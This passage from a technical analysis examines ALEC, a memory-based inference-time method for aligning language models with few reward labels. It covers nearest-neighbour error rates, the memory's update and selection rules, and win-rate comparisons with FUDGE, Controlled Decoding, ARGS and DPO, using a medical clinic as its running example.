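| Neighbours, *D* = 2 | *n*^(−1/4) | 16 times | 16,000 |
| Neighbours, *D* = 5 | *n*^(−1/7) | 128 times | 128,000 |
| Neighbours, *D* = 10 | *n*^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | about 4.1 million |

Both rates assume that the labelled texts are independent samples of the texts the clinic will score, and that the noise has a limited variance. The neighbour rate also requires a reward that changes smoothly across the embedding and enough stored texts in every region. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) shows that the standard method can learn more slowly when some regions are nearly empty, and that adapting *k* to each region helps. At the clinic, those regions would contain the questions that patients rarely ask. A system that uses its estimates to decide what to write also breaks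 the assumption of independent samples, because it tends to choose texts whose scores it has overestimated.

The rates describe how the error falls, so they don't show which method is more accurate at 1,000 labels. Under the first table's assumptions, the neighbour method has a squared error of 0.50 for *D* = 10 and 0.06 for *D* = 2. A linear model with *p* features has a squared error of *p*/1,000, so it is more accurate with fewer than about 500 features for *D* = 10 and about 60 for *D* = 2. This formula underestimates the error when *p* is a large share of the number of labels *n*, so the true limits are lower. A plain linear model fitted to all 768 numbers of a typical embedding would overfit badly and be less accurate than the memory-based method. One fitted to the 20 directions in which the replies vary most would have a squared error of 0.02, provided those directions determined the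 reward.

A memory-based method can therefore do better at first if the embedding already groups texts by reward and the alternative has too many weights for the number of labels. Do and colleagues describe this situation when they say that large scorers overfit, but the theory doesn't guarantee this advantage. A small parametric model on the same embedding may do as well or better, and none of the rival methods that Do and colleagues describe is a linear model fitted to ALEC's embedding. The clinic could compare such a model with the memory-based method by fitting both to 800 of its scored replies and predicting the scores of the other 200.

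The usual statistical argument for nearest neighbours applies when data are plentiful. If the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, a linear model will always have some error, however many labels it gets, whereas the error of nearest neighbours keeps shrinking and eventually becomes lower. But with few labels, a slightly wrong model with few weights to learn is often the better choice.

### Similar texts with opposite scores

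Replies with similar embeddings can deserve very different scores. Suppose a parent asks the clinic what to give a six-year-old with a fever. One draft recommends paracetamol and warns against aspirin, while another recommends aspirin and warns against paracetamol. A general-purpose embedding will probably place the drafts close together because they share a topic and almost all their words. But a doctor would score them very differently, because aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children. If the store contains both drafts, with scores of 2 and −2, a new reply close to both gets an estimate of about 0, whichever drug it recommends.

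A small example shows why a linear model may estimate reward better than methods that use the nearest stored replies. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the topic and one that is 0.1 for safe advice and 0 for unsafe advice. The new reply is safe, at (5.0, 0.1). The nearest stored reply is unsafe, at (5.05, 0), with a score of −2. A safe reply with a score of 2 is almost three times as far away, at (5.3, 0.1). Using only the nearest reply gives an estimate of −2, and weighting both by inverse squared distance gives about −1.5. A linear model can learn to give the topic no weight, multiply the second number by 40 and subtract 2, which gives the correct score of 2. It needs enough labels to learn these weights, and it also fails if the embedding doesn't record the difference between safe and unsafe advice.

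In Kpotufe's analysis, the drafts about fever make λ very large, because the reward changes sharply over a short distance. The lowest error that any method can guarantee depends on λ^*D*/*n*, so doubling λ requires 2^*D* times as many labels to keep the error the same. That is 4 times as many with two dimensions and 1,024 times as many with ten.

The problem is worse when the memory is used to choose between replies to the same question, as in ALEC. The candidates share a topic, so their nearest neighbours will often be the same stored texts and their estimates almost equal. A memory could predict well which questions tend to get good replies and still be little help in picking the better of two replies to one question. Do and colleagues plot 50 test texts among the stored ones and take the overlap as support for their method, but it shows that the store covers the topics, not that neighbouring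 texts deserve similar scores.

Their other experiments give a better idea of how much the embedding matters. With Llama-2-7B as the base model, they replaced ALEC's sentence encoder, a small model trained to embed texts by meaning, with embeddings from Llama-2. In a separate test, they kept the encoder but looked up the stored texts *least* similar to the new one. The table gives the win rates.

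| Lookup | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest texts, sentence encoder | 60.9% | 61.6% | 52.6% |
| Nearest texts, Llama-2's embeddings | 54.3% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Farthest texts, sentence encoder | 52.3% | 56.0% | 49.2% |

With Llama-2's embeddings, the nearest texts were hardly more useful than the farthest texts found with the sentence encoder. Similar texts clearly helped when the embedding was good. But ALEC still beat the base model on two of the three tasks when it used the farthest texts, so some of its gain must come from something other than similar examples. It may come from ALEC's rule of following the language model's own preference when the memory's estimates are close. The embedding also mattered in *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2025), where an agent for a text-based cooking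 game did better with embeddings from larger language models.

A developer can also train the embedding to place texts with similar rewards close together, as Pritzel and colleagues did for Atari. They report that this helped most in games where a few pixels determine the value of an action, much as swapping two drug names can change the reward for a text. Their agent also differed from Blundell and colleagues' in other ways, so the embedding contributed less than the gap between the two agents in the table of Atari scores suggests. Training an embedding also requires fitting weights to the labels, and with only 1,000 labels the clinic would again risk the overfitting that a memory is supposed to avoid.

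## How ALEC stores and reuses scored text

Do and colleagues run ALEC (Alignment Learning with Episodic Control) in two stages. First, the language model answers 1,000 training prompts, the true reward model scores each answer, and ALEC stores the scored text. Then, when a new prompt arrives, ALEC estimates the score of several possible continuations by averaging over similar stored texts, and usually keeps the continuation with the highest estimate.

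### One score, several entries

ALEC builds a reply from blocks of up to *M* tokens. At each step, the language model samples 15 candidate blocks, and ALEC adds one to the reply. In reinforcement learning terms, choosing a block is an action, and the prompt plus the reply so far is the state. ALEC encodes the state as a single embedding, using a sentence encoder from the SentenceTransformers library.

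The true reward model scores only the finished reply, but ALEC uses that single call to give every stage of the reply a value. If a reply has *D* blocks and a final score *r*, the state after block *d* gets the return

*g* = 0.9^(*D* − *d*) × *r*

Suppose a patient asks the clinic how to treat a burn. The reply is two blocks long, and the doctor scores it 1.0. ALEC stores the finished reply with a value of 1.0 and the first block with 0.9. A five-block reply with the same score would fill five entries, with values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. The memory holds 10,000 entries and never overflowed with 1,000 calls, so each call produced at most ten entries on average.

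Successive stages of a reply share the prompt and much of their text, so their embeddings are probably close together. ALEC averages the five nearest entries. If the blocks are short, all five may come from one or two scored replies, so averaging them would cancel less error than averaging five separate labels.

The 10% discount per block brings the stored numbers closer to zero than the quantity they are meant to estimate, because Do and colleagues define the value of unfinished text as the expected final score, with no discount. If scores are positive, a candidate that ends the reply may look better than an equally good unfinished one, because the finished candidate's nearest entries are probably other finished replies. The unfinished candidate may look better if scores are negative.

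Unlike the tables Blundell and colleagues used for video games, ALEC's memory does not need to record the action, because the text after a block is added already contains that block.

### Filling the memory

To estimate the value of a new state, ALEC takes the average of the five nearest entries, weighted by cosine similarity. If the state is already in the memory, it uses the stored value instead. Suppose one of the fifteen opening blocks for the burn question tells the patient to hold the burn under cool running water. Using three neighbours instead of five to keep the arithmetic short, suppose they have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and values of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4. The estimate is

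(0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.4)) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.78 / 2.4 = 0.325

While filling the memory, ALEC takes the block with the highest estimate 70% of the time and a random one of the fifteen the other 30%. Without the random choices, the first few scores could keep steering the model towards the same kind of reply, and the memory would hold little information about other kinds. A reply of five blocks contains at least one random choice 83% of the time. Do and colleagues did not tune the 30% rate because they lacked the computing resources.

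ALEC uses its partly filled memory to guide later training replies, so its labels are online labels. The stored returns therefore reflect the outcomes of replies written with ALEC's guidance, while the formal definition of value assumes that the unguided language model finishes the reply. The procedure needs few labels but a lot of computation, since the model writes about fifteen replies' worth of text for each score.

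Suppose ALEC chooses the cool-water opening, the reply ends after one more block, and the doctor's score is 1.0. The opening then enters the memory with a return of 0.9. ALEC also moves the older entries around it towards that return, provided their similarity is at least 0.7:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (return − old value) × (similarity / sum of similarities)

| Similarity | Share of the update | Old value | New value |
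|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.292 | −0.4 | −0.21 |

Although the third neighbour is the least similar, its value changes the most because it was farthest from 0.9. These three entries would now give an estimate of 0.41 instead of 0.325, even without the new entry.

*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, George and colleagues, 2021) proposed this update for agents in mazes and video games. Hung Le co-wrote both papers. Earlier memories changed one entry at a time, and the new update was meant to spread new results faster and average out noise. The 2021 agent also trained a neural network to embed its past actions and combined the memory with a parametric value estimate. ALEC has neither trained part. It also reads the memory only by weighted average, whereas the earlier agent sometimes used the highest value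 among the neighbours.

Because of these updates, the memory does not preserve the doctors' original scores. With five equally similar neighbours, each write moves each neighbour's value a tenth of the way towards the new return. After five such updates, an entry's original value makes up only 59% of its current value, and the rest comes from similar replies added later. This smoothing helps when a promising opening happened to end badly, but it does harm when similar texts deserve opposite scores, as with the two drafts about a child's fever. If the safe draft is in the memory with a score of 2, adding the unsafe draft with a score of −2 lowers the safe draft's score to 1.6.

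The result also depends on the order of the prompts, because early entries influence later replies and go through more updates. ALEC therefore ranks the remaining prompts before each write by

insert score = estimated value + 0.1 × variance of the neighbours' values

and answers the prompt with the highest score next. The variance term favours prompts about which the memory disagrees with itself. This resembles the upper-confidence-bound rules of bandit theory, which add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. The bonus here is small. If a question's neighbours had the similarities and values from the burn example, the variance would be 0.33 and the insert score 0.36. A question with an estimate of 0.4 and neighbours in full agreement would still go first.

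The active methods described earlier use uncertainty to decide which labels to request. ALEC has 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 calls, so every prompt gets a score and the ranking affects only the order of scoring. At the clinic, questions that tend to get good replies would mostly be scored first, and those that tend to get poor ones last.

### Choosing text for a new prompt

Once the memory is full of scored text, ALEC stops calling the true reward model. For a new prompt, the language model again samples 15 blocks, and ALEC estimates the value of each resulting state. There are no random choices at this stage, but there is a test of whether the memory is certain enough. ALEC follows the memory if

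best estimate − second-best estimate > 0.1 × standard deviation of all the estimates

Suppose another patient asks about a scald, and three candidate openings have estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is 0.33, so the highest estimate must lead the second by more than a tenth of that, or 0.033. It leads by 0.3, so ALEC chooses the first opening. If the second estimate were 0.89, the lead of 0.01 would be too small, and ALEC would choose the opening with the highest probability under the language model. A block's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this fallback favours short blocks unless it is corrected for length.

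The test is less strict than the word "certain" suggests. It compares the lead only with the spread of the estimates, so estimates of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 pass as easily as estimates of 3, 2 and 1. It also doesn't measure how similar the neighbours are, so one estimate will usually lead by enough to pass even when the question is unlike every stored case. Fifteen estimates spread along a bell curve would fail the test only about one time in six. A rule that also required a minimum similarity, as ALEC's update does, would exclude some of the questions that are unlike every stored case.

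Do and colleagues used the same settings for all three tasks and all three of their main language models.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate blocks per step | 15 | Sets how much choice the memory has |
| Block length, *M* | 256 or 40 tokens | Sets how often it chooses |
| Temperature and top-*p* | 0.7 and 0.9 | Control how varied the candidates are |
| Neighbours | 5 | Entries in each average |
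| Discount per block | 0.9 | Lowers the value of earlier stages |
| Random choices | 30% | Add variety while the memory fills |
| Similarity threshold | 0.7 | Limits which entries an update can change |
| Update rate | 0.5 | Sets how far they move |
| Weight on variance | 0.1 | Affects the order of training prompts |
| Certainty threshold | 0.1 | Sets the lead needed to overrule the language model |

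### Blocks of 256 and 40 tokens

A 200-token reply, or about 150 words, fits in one block when *M* is 256. The language model then writes 15 complete replies and the memory picks one, which amounts to Best-of-15 with the memory as the scorer. Every comparison is between finished replies, and the discount has no effect.

With *M* = 40, the same reply takes five steps. The model writes 15 openings, the memory selects one, the model writes 15 continuations of it, and so on. The model still samples about 3,000 tokens in total, but the memory selects five times instead of once.

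Selecting a reply in short blocks can produce replies that the model would seldom write in a single attempt. Suppose a good reply needs five good blocks in a row, and the model writes each one 30% of the time. Only 0.24% of its complete replies are good, and the chance of finding one among 15 is about 4%. If a perfect scorer instead picks each block from 15 candidates, the chance that at least one candidate is good is 99.5% at each step, and the whole reply succeeds 98% of the time.

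ALEC's scorer isn't perfect, and short blocks make its task harder. It has to predict from 40 tokens how a reply will end, and an early mistake limits every later choice. Short blocks also let the output move further from the base model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this blockwise selection, uses the Best-of-*K* formula as an upper limit on each block's KL divergence. With 15 candidates, the total limit rises from 1.77 for one block to 8.9 for five.

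Mudgal and colleagues measured both effects with a trained scorer. When the reward was the length of the reply, blockwise selection from 6 candidates gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete replies. They also tested blocks of up to 32 tokens on helpful and harmless dialogue, and longer blocks gave better win rates for the same KL divergence. Blockwise selection also lets a service show the start of a reply before the rest is generated, which matters for long texts.

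### The trained scorers that ALEC replaces

FUDGE, Controlled Decoding and ARGS are parametric methods that use a trained scorer to guide a language model without changing the model itself. They differ in what the scorer learns about unfinished text, which nobody has judged.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will have some property, such as formality. Every beginning of a training text gets the label of the whole. One label therefore yields many training examples, so this economy is not peculiar to ALEC. When the model writes, the method multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the classifier's prediction:

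P(next token | text so far, property) ∝ P(property | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far)

Suppose the language model gives "want" a probability of 40% and "prefer" 10%, and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that the sentence will be formal after "want" and a 90% chance after "prefer". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 for "want" and 0.09 for "prefer", so "prefer" becomes slightly more likely. The calculation covers only the 200 most probable tokens, which saves time.

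The method can choose earlier words to fit a later requirement. In a test on rhyming couplets, the model had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, and it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would fall there. Yang and Klein trained the couplet classifiers on 10 million machine-written texts, which a simple program could label automatically. Do and colleagues used a version for reward scores instead of yes-or-no properties, in which the scorer learns to predict the final score from every unfinished stage of the text.

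The final score of one text is a noisy guide to its opening. Controlled Decoding reduces this noise by training the scorer on a consistency rule:

value of unfinished text = average value one token later, weighted by the language model's probabilities

For example, if the model would continue "Hold the burn under" with "running" 70% of the time and "ice" 30% of the time, and the scorer scores these continuations 1 and −1, the target for the unfinished text is 0.4. Only the finished text needs a real score, and all other targets come from the scorer's estimates. When there are few real scores, the scorer therefore learns mostly from its own early guesses.

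Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's human preferences and used it to score replies to a large collection of Reddit conversations. Even with this many scores, their scorer picked the reply that people preferred in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. The scorer guides writing either by multiplying each token's probability by e^(λ × value), where λ sets the scorer's influence, or by picking the best of several blocks of text.

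ARGS skips the problem of unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of complete replies, then apply it to text that is still in progress. Each of the most probable next tokens gets the score

language model's output + *w* × reward of the text so far with that token

and the method takes the highest or samples in proportion to these scores. With 10 possible tokens at each step, a reply of 128 tokens needs 1,280 evaluations by the learned reward model. Khanov and colleagues trained that model on a data set of 112,000 comparisons, over a hundred times the clinic's budget. The best weight *w* also varies. They used 1.5 for one family of models and 2 for another, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which still includes ARGS as a baseline, uses 0.5 for most of its tests and 1.0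 for Anthropic's data.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete replies may give unfinished text any score. For example, a model could score every finished reply correctly and every unfinished one as zero, and still meet its training objective perfectly. ARGS would then write exactly as the unguided model does until the last token. Real reward models may do better than this, since they probably apply some of what they learned about complete replies to unfinished ones, but the training doesn't require it.

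Rashid and colleagues close the gap by training on pairs of unfinished texts, each with the label of the complete reply it came from. In their experiments, this method did better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding. Do and colleagues did not compare ALEC with it. The gap matters less with blocks of 256 tokens than with blocks of 40, because with the longer blocks ARGS mostly scores complete replies, as it was trained to do.

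| Method | What it trains | Where the value of unfinished text comes from | How it changes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A predictor of the final outcome | The outcome of that particular text | Multiplies token probabilities |
| Controlled Decoding | A value estimator | The average value one token later | Multiplies token probabilities or picks a block |
| ARGS | A reward model for complete replies | The same reward model, outside its training | Adds reward to the language model's output |
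| ALEC | Nothing | Discounted scores of similar stored texts | Picks a block if the memory's lead is large enough |

The table describes the original methods, but Do and colleagues had the trained scorers choose among 15 blocks in their experiments, as ALEC does. They ran Controlled Decoding and ARGS both with and without the language model's own probabilities in the score.

As a reasonable alternative to averaging, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring unfinished text by its best possible completion. Suppose half the replies that start a certain way score 2 and the other half score −2. The average is 0 and the best completion scores 2. The right value for choosing a block lies between the two, because a method that chooses again later can avoid some of the bad endings but not all of them.

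### What selection cannot add

ALEC can only choose among blocks that the base model proposes, however good its memory is. If the model writes a suitable reply 5% of the time, 15 complete candidates have a 54% chance of including at least one. At 1% the chance falls to 14%, and at 0.1% to 1.5%. More labels would not change these figures. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of what a method can learn, which requires both a finite number of training examples and a finite number of candidates for each new prompt.

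Sampling more candidates helps only until over-optimization sets in. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect this problem with the rarity of good replies. They measure how well the base model covers good replies with a number *C*. If the ideal is one particular reply that the model writes with probability *p*, then *C* is 1/*p*. For any method that selects with an imperfect scorer, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the ideal by at least

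¼ × √(*C* × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the base model's replies. With a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 if the model writes the ideal reply once in 100 attempts and 0.5 if it does so once in 400. This is a worst case, and real errors may do less damage. But Huang and colleagues prove that it holds regardless of computing power, so a rare good reply demands a more accurate scorer as well as more candidates.

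In theory, fine-tuning can make better use of rare replies than ALEC can. If the base model writes a reply once in 1,000 attempts, and that reply scores four points higher than any other, the exact solution to the fine-tuning problem with β = 0.5 raises its probability from 0.1% to 75%. ALEC chooses among 15 complete replies, and in more than 98% of cases this one would not be among them. To reach 75% with fine-tuning, though, developers need a reward model that scores the reply correctly, and 1,000 labels may not be enough to train one.

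Both approaches fail when the base model gives the right text almost no probability. If the clinic opened a walk-in burns service last month, the service is not in the model's training data, and none of the model's 15 candidates will mention it. Even if a doctor marked down every reply that leaves the service out, there would be no better candidate to choose.

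## What ALEC achieved with 1,000 reward-model calls

Do and colleagues tested ALEC on three open language models from 2023: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three already followed instructions, so the experiments measured what ALEC could add to a working assistant. The models continued conversations from Anthropic's data for the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, and summarized Reddit posts for the third task.

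The true reward models were small public ones with 72 to 74% accuracy. Ray2333, in *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, describes the harmlessness model as nearly as accurate as larger ones. That model was trained on the same Anthropic data set that the test conversations came from, so it was scoring the kind of text it was trained on.

### Win rates by model and task

The table gives each method's average win rate over the base model on the three tasks, with blocks of up to 256 tokens. "With probabilities" marks the versions that combine the trained scorer with the language model's own probabilities.

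| Method | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC | 58.4% | 59.8% | 54.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| DPO, β = 100 | 49.9% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| ARGS | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.7% |
| ARGS with probabilities | 49.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Controlled Decoding | 50.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| Controlled Decoding with probabilities | 48.4% | 48.5% | 48.6% |
| FUDGE | 48.3% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
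| Random choice among the candidates | 47.6% | 49.2% | 48.7% |

The paper prints 45.7% for random choice on Llama-2, but its results for the three tasks average 47.6%.

The smallest test set has about 1,000 prompts, so an average over three tasks has a sampling error of at most about ±1.8 points. ALEC leads DPO by 4 to 9 points, too much to be explained by the choice of test prompts. With 40-token blocks, ALEC averaged 57.9%, 59.1% and 54.8%, almost the same as with long blocks. Selecting more often did not help overall, although it should help a lot with a perfect scorer.

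The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table compares ALEC with whichever rival did best on each task, again with long blocks.

| Model and task | ALEC | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmlessness | 60.9% | 53.4% | ARGS with probabilities |
| Llama-2, helpfulness | 61.6% | 50.8% | ARGS with probabilities |
| Llama-2, summaries | 52.6% | 53.4% | ARGS |
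| Vicuna, harmlessness | 73.4% | 61.7% | ARGS with probabilities |
| Vicuna, helpfulness | 54.4% | 53.6% | DPO, β = 100 |
| Vicuna, summaries | 51.6% | 59.9% | Controlled Decoding |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 56.9% | 56.7% | ARGS with probabilities |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 51.9% | 53.6% | DPO, β = 0.01 |
| Mistral, summaries | 55.8% | 57.2% | Controlled Decoding with probabilities |

ALEC has a clear lead in three of the nine cases, and those three account for most of its advantage in the averages. For summaries, a trained scorer did at least slightly better than ALEC on every model. But picking the best of seven rivals after seeing the results favors the rivals, and none of them was reliable. ARGS with probabilities won 61.7% on Vicuna's harmlessness task but only 35.3% on its helpfulness task. ALEC never fell below 50%, which matters to a clinic that must choose one method in advance.

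With larger language models, ALEC kept its lead but improved on the base model by a little less. Do and colleagues tested two models with 13 billion weights, comparing ALEC with DPO at β = 0.1 and Controlled Decoding with probabilities.

| Model and method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, ALEC | 59.2% | 55.6% | 52.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, DPO | 50.2% | 52.3% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
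| Llama-2-13B, Controlled Decoding | 48.9% | 46.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| Vicuna-13B, ALEC | 67.1% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, DPO | 49.5% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| Vicuna-13B, Controlled Decoding | 53.9% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |

### How well the memory ranks replies

Best-of-*K* with the true reward model shows how much ALEC could still improve. On Vicuna-7B its win rates were 86.3% for harmlessness, 88.0% for helpfulness and 86.6% for summaries, but it needs far more than the budget of 1,000 calls. The paper doesn't give *K* for these results. If all the replies come from the same model with the same settings, the best of *K* replies beats one more reply with probability *K*/(*K* + 1), because each of the *K* + 1 replies is equally likely to be the best. This probability is 93.8% for *K* = 15, and win rates of 86 to 88% correspond to six or seven replies.

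The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how well ALEC's memory ranks the candidates for a prompt. Suppose the true scores and the memory's estimates both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. When the memory picks the best of 15 complete replies, its win rate should be about

Φ(1.74ρ / √(2 − 0.70ρ²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A correlation of 1 gives the 94% of a perfect scorer, and 0 gives 50%. Vicuna's results correspond to a correlation of about 0.49 for harmlessness, 0.09 for helpfulness and 0.03 for summaries.

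Do and colleagues also varied the number of candidates on Vicuna's harmlessness task, and a single correlation of 0.49 fits those results fairly well.

| Candidates | Measured win rate | Expected with ρ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.1% | 62% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 68% |
| 9 | 68.5% | 70% |
| 15 | 73.4% | 73% |

So the memory worked well for Vicuna's harmlessness task and hardly at all for its other two. This may be because harmlessness often depends on whether a reply refuses a bad request, which an embedding probably records, while two helpful replies to the same question differ in subtler ways. A method could also learn to compare two candidates directly instead of estimating a score for each. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* does this by training a comparator and running a tournament between the candidates, but it offers a theory rather than a test on ALEC's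 tasks.

The formula also raises doubts about the trained scorers. On Mistral's helpfulness task, ARGS and Controlled Decoding had win rates of only 31 to 33%, compared with 48% for random choice. A scorer that had learned nothing should do about as well as random choice. These scorers tended to rank worse replies higher, with a correlation near −0.4 for ARGS, and picking the *lowest*-scoring candidate might have won almost 70%. Such a consistent reversal suggests a fault in the training or set-up as well as a shortage of labels. A check on 100 held-out labels would probably have revealed the reversal.

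FUDGE's averages were within a point of random choice on all three models, so its small network learned almost nothing useful. Do and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of parametric scorers when labels are few, and the results are consistent with that. Gao and colleagues' reward models likewise learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But Do and colleagues give one training recipe for each scorer and do not report how the results change with other learning rates or network sizes.

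### What random choice and the model's own choice can achieve

Random choice should win about 50% of comparisons against the base model, because picking one of 15 samples at random is equivalent to sampling one reply. With 40-token blocks on Llama-2, it won only 44.0%, 42.3% and 44.2% on the three tasks. A sampling error of three points can't explain these shortfalls. The base model's replies may have been generated with different settings, such as always taking the most probable token. Ties between identical replies may also have lowered the win rate, because they don't count as wins.

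For Llama-2, comparing win rates with 50% therefore understates ALEC's improvement. Its win rates on harmlessness and helpfulness with long blocks are 11 or 12 points above 50%, but about 15 points above those of random choice. If Do and colleagues sampled DPO's replies in the same way as the candidates, the comparison with 50% understates DPO's improvement too.

Some of ALEC's gain over random choice probably comes from its rule of following the language model when the memory's estimates are close. Even without labels, choosing the most probable of 15 replies may beat choosing at random. The paper has no test of that rule alone.

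One ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method, suggests that ALEC's fallback, the language model, wins more than 50% of the time. Raising the certainty threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 makes ALEC use the fallback more often. If the 15 estimates follow a bell curve, the fallback's share of choices rises from about one in six to three in five. If it won only 50% of the time, the overall win rate should have dropped from 60.9% to about 55%, but it dropped only to 60.7%.

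The language model's own choice may therefore be nearly as good as the memory's. This is uncertain because real estimates may not follow a bell curve, and because the higher threshold sets aside the memory's choice mainly in close cases, where that choice matters least. The paper also says the ablation used Vicuna, whose main harmlessness result is 73.4%, but the 60.9% figure matches Llama-2's result to two decimal places, so the Vicuna label is probably wrong.

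Other ablations show that a badly built memory makes results worse, but they don't show that a good one beats the fallback. The table gives Llama-2's harmlessness win rates.

| Version of ALEC | 256-token blocks | 40-token blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| New entries added, old ones never updated | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Prompts ordered by estimated value alone | 43.6% | 43.0% |
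| Farthest stored texts instead of nearest | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| Random choice, no memory | 45.5% | 44.0% |

With short blocks, using the farthest texts scored only four points lower than using the nearest, and still beat random choice by almost thirteen. The pattern was the same for helpfulness, with 61.8% for the nearest texts, 56.8% for the farthest and 42.3% for random choice. Looking up similar cases, the main idea behind ALEC, therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gain over random choice on these two tasks with short blocks.

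The third row of the table is even harder to explain. Removing the small bonus for uncertainty should change only the order in which ALEC scores the prompts, yet the win rate falls by 17 points, below that of random choice. Do and colleagues suggest that early samples bias the later estimates and that repeated updates smooth the stored values too much. If so, a clinic could choose the right questions to score and still end up with a poor memory because of the order in which it scored them. The two versions may also differ in a way the paper does not describe.

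### Whether DPO had a fair trial

The comparison with DPO matters most for the claim that memory beats fine-tuning, because DPO is the only rival that changes the language model's weights. The paper limits every method to "1000 training samples" but does not say whether DPO had 1,000 pairs, which would take twice as many reward-model calls as ALEC used, or 500 pairs, which would take the same number. This is also unclear for ARGS, whose scorer learns from pairs too.

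If DPO had 2,000 calls, its failure to improve is stronger evidence for ALEC. If it had 500 pairs, it saw only half as many prompts. A more serious concern is that DPO may not have learned much before its training ended.

The two values of β in the main table differ by a factor of 10,000 and should in theory produce very different models, yet they gave almost the same win rates. When one reply scores two points above another, the ideal solution with β = 100 raises its relative likelihood by only 2%, so a win rate near 50% is expected. With β = 0.01, the ideal solution multiplies that relative likelihood by e²⁰⁰, so a fully trained model should have changed enormously, for better or worse. Its win rate also stayed near 50%, which suggests that training stopped long before it reached that solution.

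The training settings make this plausible. Do and colleagues trained DPO for one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.000005 and combined the gradients from eight steps into each update. If each step handled one pair, 1,000 pairs gave 125 updates and 500 pairs gave about 62. The learning rate also rose from zero during the first tenth of training and then fell.

Some published example settings train considerably more than ALEC's baseline. An example from kvcache-ai, which develops software for running and training language models, is meant for up to 1,000 samples. It uses the same learning rate, schedule and accumulation as the baseline, but makes three passes instead of one, with β = 0.1. Swift's *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation* uses two passes and a learning rate ten times as high as the baseline's. PaddleNLP's *飞桨大模型套件 DPO 文档*, a guide to DPO for another software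 package, defaults to one pass and a learning rate only a fifth of the baseline's. One pass is therefore a normal starting point, but it can't be expected to suit 1,000 samples without some tuning.

Two results suggest that undertraining is not the whole explanation. DPO still averaged only 51.2% and 49.9% with the 13-billion-weight models, which used the more common β = 0.1. On Llama-2's harmlessness task, Do and colleagues also varied β to move DPO different distances from the base model. They report that none of ALEC's rivals surpassed the base model, while ALEC improved with distance. But they do not report training for longer in either experiment. Repeating the comparison with three training passes, several learning rates and a record of DPO's loss would settle much of the question.

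ALEC and DPO also differed in several ways in this comparison. ALEC had the advantage of online labels, while DPO's labels were all for the base model's replies. The experiments include neither ordinary online DPO nor the active online fine-tuning method that Liu and colleagues published a year before ALEC appeared.

ALEC also wrote 15 candidates for each test prompt and chose among them, whereas the DPO-trained model wrote one reply. The DPO model could also have written 15 candidates and ranked them without new labels, using the reward defined by its own probabilities. This might have helped even a weakly trained model. The comparison shows that ALEC beat one light run of offline DPO, but not that memory beats fine-tuning at 1,000 labels.

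### A judge that did not teach ALEC

The reward model that supplied ALEC's labels also determined which method won, so some of ALEC's gain may reflect that model's biases rather than better replies.

Do and colleagues therefore used Command-R+, a language model from Cohere with 104 billion weights, to score four methods' replies to 200 prompts for each task from 1 to 10. They counted equal scores as draws. All the replies came from Llama-2, with 40-token blocks.

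| ALEC against | Task | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Harmlessness | 12% | 79% | 9% |
| Controlled Decoding | Harmlessness | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| ARGS | Harmlessness | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| FUDGE | Helpfulness | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Controlled Decoding | Helpfulness | 32.5% | 53% | 14.5% |
| ARGS | Helpfulness | 28.5% | 51.5% | 20% |
| FUDGE | Summaries | 37.5% | 51% | 11.5% |
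| Controlled Decoding | Summaries | 44% | 48.5% | 7.5% |
| ARGS | Summaries | 23.5% | 66% | 10.5% |

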